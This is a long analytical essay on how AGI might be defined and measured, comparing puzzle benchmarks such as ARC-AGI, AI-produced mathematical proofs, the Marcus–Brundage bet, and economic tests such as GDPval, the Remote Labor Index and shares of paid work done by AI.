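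GPT-4 did poorly on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In 2023, Yudong Xu and colleagues gave it 50 of the most straightforward ones, and it solved 13. The often-quoted score of 5% belongs to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. *H-ARC*, a 2024 study by LeGris and colleagues, found that people averaged about 64% on the harder public set, though nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. The puzzles are therefore harder for an individual than the usual descriptions suggest.

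A system may also solve a puzzle about loops without a general idea of inside and outside. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell made ConceptARC in 2023 to test for this. They chose 16 simple concepts and wrote ten puzzles for each, so that a solver who had grasped a concept should get most of its ten right. People got 91% right, while GPT-4 got 33%, even after Mitchell and two colleagues gave it fuller instructions and a worked example.

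### Familiar tasks with the rules changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues took tasks that GPT-4 did well and changed one of the usual assumptions. For example, they asked it to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where 10 comes right after 8. "27" then means two nines and seven, which is 25 in ordinary numbers, and "62" means 56. The sum is 81, or nine nines, so in base 9, 27 + 62 = 100.

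GPT-4 was almost perfect at arithmetic in base 10 and much worse in base 9, although it usually passed simple checks of whether it understood base 9. It also did worse when Wu and colleagues gave it a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and when they swapped the bishops and knights in chess.

GPT-4's results on sums in different number bases suggest that it had learned procedures that went beyond its examples but depended heavily on familiar conditions. It did better in base 9 than it would have by memorising sums, which would have got it almost no right answers. But changing the base affected its accuracy more than it should have if GPT-4 had learned a fully general procedure for carrying digits. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use and often write about, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses.

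One reply is that most people would also do worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10, at least at first. Wu and colleagues expected this, but thought people would get the right answers given enough time. GPT-4 still did worse in base 9 when they let it reason step by step, and worked examples narrowed the gap without closing it.

Text input was evidently not GPT-4's main obstacle on the grid puzzles, though another reply to the results is that it made the puzzles unfair. A person sees a loop at once, while the model had to find it in rows of numbers. When Xu and colleagues used another program to describe each grid as a list of objects, GPT-4 solved nearly twice as many puzzles, which gives this reply some support. But finding the objects is much of the puzzle, so the program did part of the work. When Mitchell and her colleagues showed pictures of the simplest ConceptARC puzzles to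 the version of GPT-4 that could process images, it solved only about a quarter, while the text version solved about two thirds.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to a similar study that used letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. They showed that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when it could write and run code, and argued that it had struggled with counting rather than with seeing the analogy. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research got GPT-4o to 50% on the public ARC set by having it write about 8,000 programs per puzzle and keeping the ones that fitted the examples. These results show that the models had abilities a plain prompt didn't bring out. But by Chollet's standard, a solver that needs thousands of guesses isn't adapting very efficiently.

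GPT-4 could adapt to new problems a little, but much less well than most people. If a definition of AGI requires adapting roughly as well as people do, GPT-4 doesn't meet it, and better prompts wouldn't have changed that.

### From still puzzles to games

Later models did far better. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the harder ARC-AGI-2, on which reasoning models then scored only a few per cent. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, had scored above 90% on both tests, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

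ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the still puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to try actions, see what happens, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs, with people's results as the baseline. Actions are a measure of experience, so the score includes one part of Chollet's denominator.

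When the test launched, the best models scored below 1%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet told Fast Company any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. Improvement was rapid on the standard harness, where GPT-5.5 got 0.43%, Claude Opus 4.8 got 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% less than two months later. With a different harness, GPT-6 Astra got 99.9%.

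### Two harnesses

The difference between Astra's two scores is about memory. In the standard harness, a model writes notes to itself and decides which ones to keep. In the "Provider Adapter", the harness also preserves the private reasoning the model did before earlier moves, and it summarizes the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each setting for how much the model reasons before acting, including these:

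| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning, and the adapter runs were also cheaper. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* repeats a report that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6% and that the figure then "jumped" to 99.9%. The table shows that these are the scores at two reasoning settings, though choosing the higher one for the headline still makes a model look better.

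OpenAI had complained about the original harness before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarized the old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

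They have a point. The adapter lets the model keep its own thoughts and gives it no information about the games. It would be odd to judge how fast a person learns while making her forget her plan after every move. But ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down. A competent adult with a notebook can do that, but Astra did it only in part.

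The most widely shared comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, used scores from different harnesses. TNW made this mistake in its launch coverage, as it admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the harness it makes, compared with 30.16% with the standard one. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is right, Astra wasn't alone in being able to learn the games, and much of the difficulty in ARC-AGI-3 lay in keeping track of what one had learned.

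### Why a high score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It compared Astra with about 500 members of the public who had played the games and were not chosen for any talent at puzzles. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the players who completed it. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

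Still, the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score wouldn't be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Most skills people learn, such as nursing or running a restaurant, aren't like that. The definition covers "any skill a human can" acquire, and these games are a small and orderly sample of those skills.

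Counting actions also leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because it measures how much experience a model gets inside a game but not how much it had in training. A model that practised on thousands of similar games beforehand could need very few actions and still be an inefficient learner by his formula. Joscha Bach's complaint about systems that have to read far more than we do applies to Astra as much as to GPT-4.

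Astra also doesn't keep what it learns, whereas a person who has played one of these games can play it better the next week. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that Astra meets the consultancy's lowest standard for AGI, but concedes that "the learning dies with the run".

The test is still better evidence of adaptation than an exam, because a model can't simply recall the rules of a game it has never seen. A very low score would be a good reason to deny that a system is AGI in ARC Prize's sense, though a high score can't establish that it is.

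But how low a score is too low depends on how well people do. Alberto writes that people reliably score over 90%, while OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize says humans can solve all of the games, but this doesn't mean that an average person solves all of them. If OpenAI's estimate is about right, a standard close to 100% is too strict here, just as it is on the Hendrycks score.

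### What AI discovered in 2026

Success at games of this kind isn't discovery, because people had already solved them. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, isn't discovery either, because the people who wrote the problems know the answers. Very few people could solve these problems, but solving them can't show that a system is able to go beyond what people already know.

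Kwon seems to have been right in March 2024 that GPT-4 couldn't solve new problems. It had not solved any famous open problem. Two and a half years later the situation was very different, at least in mathematics.

OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks. In August, the mathematician Daniel Litt conceded a bet that AI couldn't write a paper worthy of a leading journal. He had made the bet after mocking the hype about AI in March 2025. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* describes the bet and its outcome.

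In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each. AGI Society points out that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra formalized and verified it. When AGI Society wrote this on 10 September, the proof had not yet been independently checked.

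On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. In *AI #189*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the release included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, and that the model averaged three hours of heavy computing per question.

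The most famous claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Inc. Russia, the original proof had more than 17 million lines of Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and all the main ones succeeded. The Clay institute had not yet recognized the problem as solved. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines. The shorter version should be easier for people to study.

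If the proof-checking program Lean accepts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that is strong evidence, because the check doesn't rely on a human referee to notice gaps. It shows that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has added an extra assumption. They also have to understand the proof, which may take much longer than checking it.

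Most of these results came from Claude, Sol and an unreleased model, so they are not evidence about Astra. Inc. Russia mentions two results that physicists obtained with Astra. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran wrote an 83-page paper on a new mathematical approach to quantizing gravity. Nathaniel Craig proposed a way to describe the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points in space and time, a problem physicists have worked on for more than 50 years. Chandrasekaran's theory is still under discussion, and Craig says his approach needs further research before it can be used. Both results are promising, but neither is yet a solution to a longstanding problem.

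### Who deserves the credit

People chose most of these problems and checked many of the answers, but choosing the problems is a weak reason to credit them with the discoveries and say the AI only helped. Anyone can find the Riemann hypothesis on a list. When a supervisor gives a student a famous problem and the student solves it, the student gets most of the credit. Kwon's wording supports this, since he asked whether a system can devise solutions, not whether it can pick questions.

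Human checking is usually not a good reason to deny that a system solved a problem. A referee who reads a proof and finds it correct hasn't discovered the theorem. Checking matters more if the system produces a thousand attempts, can't tell which is right and leaves people to find it, because those people have then done a large part of the work. But if the system can run the proof checker Lean itself, it can discard its own failed attempts.

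The help people give between the question and the answer matters much more. Claude was an extremely good assistant if Alpöge supplied the main idea and Claude filled in the details, but it devised the solution itself if he only asked for a proof and kept telling it to continue. Inc. Russia reports only that they worked together. One could learn more by testing whether the same version of Claude can solve the problem again without his suggestions or access to the published proof.

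OpenAI's October release is better evidence in this respect, though its individual results are less famous. When a model produces hundreds of manuscripts, it seems unlikely that people supplied the main idea for each. However, somebody may have selected them from a much larger number of failures, and OpenAI's account isn't independent.

People clearly keep the credit for choosing which problems to work on. Wiles decided to spend years on a problem that many colleagues thought was out of reach, and part of scientific talent is knowing which questions are worth the effort. A system that solves whatever people give it lacks this talent, or at least hasn't shown it. That is a reason to doubt that it has the autonomy to run a research programme alone, but its proofs are no less new because people chose the problems.

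### Mathematics and everything else

Kwon spoke of "longstanding challenges" in general. If one challenge in any field is enough, his test doesn't measure generality, because two programs that nobody calls AGI would pass it. In 1996 EQP, which could only search for proofs from equations, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which can't write a sentence, made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years.

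A system can make discoveries without being generally intelligent, so discovery is not enough for human-level AGI. It is not necessary either, since nearly everyone is generally intelligent without making discoveries.

If the test requires discoveries in many fields, discoveries in mathematics alone don't meet it. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof quickly and the model can try again at once, whereas a new cancer drug may need years of trials. Inc. Russia makes the same point about physics, chemistry and biology, where AI can't shorten the time an experiment takes. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected that Astra, too, would do best where answers are easy to verify. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued in February that people were confusing high scores on benchmarks, which can often be gamed, with real-world flexibility. An open problem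 is harder to game than a benchmark, but solving one is still weak evidence of flexibility outside mathematics.

Yet Claude and OpenAI's models are broader than EQP. The same kind of system that finds a proof can also write code, draft a contract and explain the proof to a beginner. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up and most of the ideas came from Claude, it would be hard to deny that a broad AI system has devised a novel solution to a longstanding challenge. It would have met Kwon's condition in one field, while GPT-4 did not meet it in any.

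### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

A bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, provides a test that combines both abilities. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), they listed ten tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

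They describe four tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. In the order they give them, these seem to be:

| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
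| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
| The most proficient people | write books worthy of a Pulitzer; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

An AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. Ten separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task to some degree. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources. Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

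A system that did everything on the list up to the expert level would score six points and still need two of the last four to pass. An ordinary adult would score at most four. The test is much too hard to be a minimum for human-level AGI, as Forrester objects and as a reader objected when Marcus published the bet. The original wording avoids this problem, because a result can be strong evidence for generality without being required for it. But Marcus brought up the same tasks in September when he rejected Huang's claim that AGI had arrived, and failing a test this hard is weak evidence against AGI.

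In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to an early copy of its *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. There were only 54 forecasters, and they knew nothing of later models. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That doesn't settle much either, because the judges are supposed to consider what is feasible, and AI may not have succeeded at a task only because nobody has spent the money to try.

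Astra's best prospects are probably the games and the formal proofs. ARC-AGI-3 required it to learn unfamiliar games, but these were turn-based games on coloured grids, and most video games are far more complicated. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to formalization, but the amended standard requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The obituaries and legal briefs look harder because they must contain no invented facts. Live Science reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra on OpenAI's own tests and 51% on those of Artificial Analysis, an independent firm. The tests evidently measure different things, but even at the lower rate, many obituaries would fail.

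The outcome of the bet may depend on the writing tasks. Mowshowitz wrote in late November that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at writing. If they still can't produce either a prize-worthy book or a prize-worthy screenplay by the end of 2027, Brundage will win only if they can do all eight other tasks, including making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

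## How much of the economy's work an AGI must do

The idea of testing AI on ordinary work is older than OpenAI. Most adults can hold down a job, though most couldn't do the harder tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet. Kwon's first objection to calling GPT-4 AGI was that people were still doing nearly all ordinary work.

### From Nilsson's jobs to Kwon's ratio

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. His test would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines could "acceptably" do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints the sample of jobs he took from an American job bank. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal and marriage counsellor, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide, so a system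 that only handles text could not do many of the jobs.

Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied, "After all, humans do all of those things." Humans collectively do, but no single person could do every job on the list. This is a problem if an AI must be able to do 100% of the jobs to count as human-level, but not if the fraction it can do only measures progress.

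He also thought it was enough that we could automate the jobs, even if nobody had. One of his reasons was that many jobs will disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) suggests running the test by listing economically important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each. But passing an exam may not show that a machine can do the job, as with GPT-4 and the bar exam.

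The Charter kept Nilsson's idea of measuring AI by paid work but raised the standard from doing the work acceptably to doing it better than people. It also refers to "work" instead of jobs, so doing part of a job may count. In 2024 Kwon returned to the question Nilsson had set aside of how much of the work AI is actually doing.

The *capability share* is the fraction of paid human work that AI could do at acceptable quality and cost, and the *use share* is the fraction that AI is doing now. The Charter's condition concerns the capability share, but with a stricter standard of quality. Surveys of when experts expect machines to be able to do every job also concern the capability share. Kwon's ratio measures the use share. If that share is $u$, the ratio of human work to AI work is $(1-u)/u$.

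Kwon did not say how much of the economy's work an AGI must do, or what unit to measure it in. The natural unit is the time a person would have needed to do the same work. Counting machine time would give GPT-4 a tiny share, because it writes a page in seconds, while counting words might already have made it one of the world's largest producers of text.

### A three-job economy

Suppose an economy has three jobs, and we know how much of each an AI could do:

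| Job | Hours | Hourly wage | AI could do | Hours AI could do | Wages for those hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 40 | $20 | 75% | 30 | $600 |
| Accountant | 40 | $50 | 50% | 20 | $1,000 |
| Surgeon | 20 | $100 | 10% | 2 | $200 |
| **Total** | **100** | | | **52** | **$1,800 of $4,800** |

Employers actually use the AI for three of the 100 hours. Its use share is therefore 3%, and the ratio of human to AI work is 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. Whether it can do "most" of the work depends on what we count:

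| Reading of "most" | Result | Does the AI pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Most hours | 52% | yes |
| Most wages | 37.5% | no |
| Most jobs, from start to finish | 0 of 3 | no |
| At least half the hours in most jobs | 2 of 3 | yes |
| Most of the work now being done | 3% | no |

The Charter's phrase "economically valuable" is a reason to weight the work by wages, which roughly measure what employers think it is worth. The AI fails when the work is weighted that way. The 52% figure is also too high if the AI only matches the accountant at her work, because the Charter's standard is to "outperform" humans. Leaving out her 20 hours lowers the figure to 32%.

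Now suppose employers get used to the AI and give it 30 hours of work instead of three. Kwon's ratio drops from 32:1 to about 2:1, though the AI itself hasn't improved.

### Tasks and jobs

The percentages in the example assume that we can divide a job into tasks and count them. A software engineer who helped to build Writely, the program that became Google Docs, tried this with GPT-4 and his own career in Second Thoughts' *What Will It Take For An AI To Do My Job?*

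One of his old problems was to find which part of a document had changed, in the very slow web browsers of 2005. He had solved it by working inwards from both ends and comparing large chunks of text. When he gave GPT-4 hints, it came up with each part of this solution at some point but never combined them. In two sessions, every program it wrote was wrong, too slow or both. It did much better on the familiar problem of merging several people's edits, for which it recommended code that turned out to have been written for Google Docs.

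He couldn't even pose other parts of the job to GPT-4. After Google bought Writely, he had to choose a storage system, and one meeting covered 14 of them. He spent weeks reading design documents and talking to people, some of whom had out-of-date information or favoured the system they had built. Later, a new search feature needed six times the expected computing power, and the team took months to trace this to a few hundred widely shared files among hundreds of millions.

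Much of the work in these cases was finding out what the task was. Somebody who writes a task down clearly enough to test an AI on it has already done part of the job, so a capability share based on such tasks will tend to be too high.

On the other hand, an AI doesn't have to do a whole job to displace people. If it does 75% of a clerk's work and needs no checking, one clerk can do the work of four. Employers may then dismiss three of every four clerks or order four times as much clerical work, depending on how much of it they want. So if an AI can't do any job from start to finish, that is weak evidence that it will have little effect on employment.

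### What "exposed" means

The month GPT-4 came out, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at OpenAI, estimated how much American work language models could affect in *GPTs are GPTs*. They used a government database of 19,265 tasks in about a thousand occupations, and counted a task as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs to do it, with no loss of quality. Both human annotators and GPT-4 labelled the tasks.

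"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that about 15% of tasks were exposed to a language model by itself, and between 47% and 56% when software that people might build on top of one was included. It also estimated that 80% of workers were in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least 50% exposed. In these last two estimates, tasks that would need extra software counted for half.

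None of these figures is the share of work that GPT-4 could do. If a model halves the time for a task, a person still does the other half. If all tasks took equally long and the model exactly halved the time for the 15% that are exposed, it would save 7.5% of working hours. Eloundou and colleagues don't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, and they don't forecast when anyone will adopt the technology.

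The labels are also opinions rather than test results. The human annotators knew language models well but mostly didn't know the occupations, and barbers were rated as reasonably exposed. For exposure to a language model alone, GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed on 80.8% of labels. Each called only about 15% of tasks exposed, so random labels in those proportions would have agreed about 75% of the time. They agreed much better about which occupations were more exposed than others, and the study is more useful for comparing occupations.

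### GDPval

OpenAI later tested models on tasks drawn from real work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the tasks were digital, for a total of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

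For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which work was the model's, because the models had recognizable styles and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The original GPT-4 was not among the models in the test. The nearest was GPT-4o, released 14 months after it, which had a win rate of 12.5% against the professionals. GPT-5 had 39%, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with wins or ties on 47.6% of tasks. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

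Work that loses to an expert's may still be good enough, so a win rate can understate the share of tasks a model can do. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts look again at the GPT-5 work that had lost, and the experts rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic. They considered the rest usable, and some of it better than the professional's. If everything that won was usable too, about 82% of GPT-5's work was acceptable. GPT-5 therefore met Nilsson's standard of acceptable work on most of these tasks, but met something like the Charter's standard on only 39% of them.

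### The price of checking

An employer who doesn't know in advance which work is usable has to pay someone to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average expert's time for a task at 404 minutes, and the time to check a model's attempt at 109 minutes. If the expert checks the attempt once and does the task herself whenever it isn't good enough, the expected time is

$$T=M+R+(1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the time for checking, $w$ the chance that the model's work is good enough, and $H$ the expert's time for the whole task. They used the win rate for $w$.

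GPT-4o took just over a minute per task, and the expert took 327 times as long. But checking and redoing the model's work brought the total to about 464 minutes, an hour longer than if she had done the task herself. A model saves time only if its win rate is above $(M+R)/H$, or about 27%, where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the time spent checking its work and $H$ is the expert's time on the task. GPT-5 was above that threshold and saved about 11% of her time.

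This is why capability shares are so sensitive to reliability. If every attempt needs a full check, a model with a 25% win rate is useless for these tasks and one with a 30% win rate is slightly useful, even though their work would look almost the same. The calculation somewhat understates how useful the models are, because people get faster at checking and can often repair a bad attempt instead of starting again.

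It also ignores the cost of serious mistakes that the checker misses. About 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts, or nearly 2% of all its attempts, were catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. The expert's work on a task cost $361 on average, and using GPT-5 saved about $55 of that. If the checker missed every catastrophic attempt, the savings would disappear once those attempts cost more than about $3,000 each on average, which a firm could easily lose on one bad tax return.

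### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used work that clients had already bought. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts their total value at more than $140,000, or about $600 each. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project. The projects included a 3D model of earbuds with five animations and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain".

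Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. GPT-4 would presumably have scored close to zero, since the agents tested ran on much later models. Less than eight months after the benchmark's release, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

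Some of this improvement came from the harness. The new agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each successful project would have cost about $950 in computing, more than clients had paid the freelancers. It often spent less, so the true figure is lower, but neither figure includes the time clients would need to sort good results from bad.

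That sorting can be difficult. For one project, the agent had to draw a floor plan and show what a redesigned bathroom would look like. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human judges on earlier models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score people gave it. An automated test of economic ability can therefore be wrong about new models, which are the ones we most want to measure.

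### Why the two scores differ

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks test digital work that people are paid to do, so the scores seem to conflict.

To explain the gap, Brand and Burnham point to the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index and to the models' weakness with images and sound. Length probably explains some of it, since win rates on GDPval fall as tasks get longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that, within the Remote Labor Index, agents did about as well on long projects as on short ones. This is also a reason for caution about applying METR's time horizons outside software.

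The kind of work seems to matter more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the results are usually text, spreadsheets or slides. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results a judge could see or hear, so it has a lot of design, video and 3D modelling. The early agents also had poor tools for such work, since they ran on Linux, which Photoshop doesn't support. At first they also had only an hour per project.

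Neither set is a random sample of the economy, so averaging the two scores would be pointless. In both, the models get all the information they need in advance and deliver once, so neither set includes clients who change their minds. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. The Writely engineer spent much of his career working out missing context. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on these benchmarks to mean that people delegate more and spend more of their time checking, not that whole jobs disappear.

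A newer benchmark of long professional tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, gives a result between the two. GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6% of its 122 public tasks, and the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%. Astra's average score was 73.1%, presumably because it got partial credit on tasks it didn't pass, but an employer may not be able to use partly finished work.

### Work that needs hands

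None of these benchmarks includes cleaning a room. Baum and Villasenor used a list of the ten most common American jobs in March 2023, which included cashier, janitor, construction worker, server and bartender. Only the bookkeeper could work entirely at a desk. They argued that most of these jobs needed far more manual dexterity than any robot had.

The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, which is certainly economically valuable. If half of all paid hours require physical work, software without a robot can't do most of the work, even if it does everything else perfectly. People who want a purely cognitive definition, as Morris and colleagues do, can restrict the test to work done at a computer, but they should say so, because the restriction may determine whether a system qualifies. GPT-4 fails either way. The best models of late 2026 may do most of some kinds of office work, but they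 are nowhere near doing most of the work in the economy.

### The moving basket

Even a perfect measurement of the share of work machines can do would depend on which year's work is counted. Two centuries ago most American workers farmed, and today only a few in a hundred do. Suppose, in round numbers, that farming once took up 70 of every 100 working hours, and that machines can now do 95% of that farm work. Those machines can do 66.5% of all the work people did then. Now suppose that people today spend 2 of every 100 hours on the farm work that machines can't do, and 98 on other work that farm machines can't do either. The machines' share of today's work is zero.

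Farm machinery can do most of the work in the fixed basket, but nobody thinks a combine harvester is AGI. Harvesters aren't highly autonomous, and adding an autopilot wouldn't make them generally intelligent. With the current basket, AI could go on taking over work for a century without ever reaching half, because a task drops out of the count once a machine takes it over and people stop being paid for it. Weighting tasks by wages doesn't help, because work that machines do cheaply soon earns hardly any wages. Statisticians measuring inflation have a similar problem, because what people buy changes along with prices.

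OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* describes the same movement in jobs that AI has already changed, with people turning to different and often new tasks, such as setting goals for AI systems, monitoring them and preparing their training material. Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, reported that some people saw AI as similar to earlier technologies that had raised productivity. If they were right, people will always have new work to move into.

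But this depends on the machine being unable to take up new work. A tractor can't do the bookkeeping jobs that the farm worker's children move into. A system that could learn any new job as quickly and cheaply as a person would do well on the current basket however often it changed, so the changing basket is less of a problem for the test than it seems. It makes sense to use both a fixed basket and the current one, and to state the year of the fixed one, because a general machine should do well on both and a narrow machine does well only on the fixed one. GPT-4 couldn't learn a job, and would have done badly on any basket that was new to it.

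### How much work AI is doing

Kwon's ratio is hard to calculate for a real economy, because nobody records the hours people would have spent on what AI now does. The nearest official evidence comes from the US Census Bureau, which regularly asks firms whether they use AI. This survey measures the share of firms that use AI, which can be very different from the use share. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts as a user, just like a company that has automated its call centre. If a fifth of firms said yes, all firms were the same size and AI did 5% of the work in those that used it, the use share would be 1% and Kwon's ratio 99 to 1. If twice as many firms said yes, the ratio would be 49 to 1, which would still look "staggeringly high".

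The use share might even stay low after AI had become better than people at everything. A Foresight Institute article cites the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that even a more productive party generally benefits from trading with a less productive one. Suppose AI is a hundred times as good as people at research and twice as good at cleaning, but computing is scarce. It makes sense to use all the computing for research and let people do the cleaning. People would then work most of the hours in an economy where AI outperformed them at every job, so AI would meet the Charter's economic condition but fail Kwon's. But Ricardo's law doesn't guarantee people a decent wage. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in the same article, takes seriously the possibility that machines will do almost all jobs for less than a person needs to live on.

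### Hard to fake or early

The best argument for an economic test is that it is hard to fake. Companies can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark, but an employer who pays for work will soon notice if it doesn't get done. The Second Thoughts article favours this test because anyone can see whether people are still doing a job by hand, and regards it as a corrective to the excitement over each new thing somebody gets a chatbot to do. Most people also care more about work than about coloured-grid puzzles, because whether they keep their jobs depends on what AI can do at work.

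The opposing argument is that how much an AI system is used depends on more than its ability. A hospital may not be allowed to let software prescribe drugs, however good it is, and a cautious bank may wait ten years to change its systems. A highly capable model that costs $1,000 an hour to run will rarely be used for filing. Profit is an even less direct measure of ability, which is one objection to the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used to define AGI.

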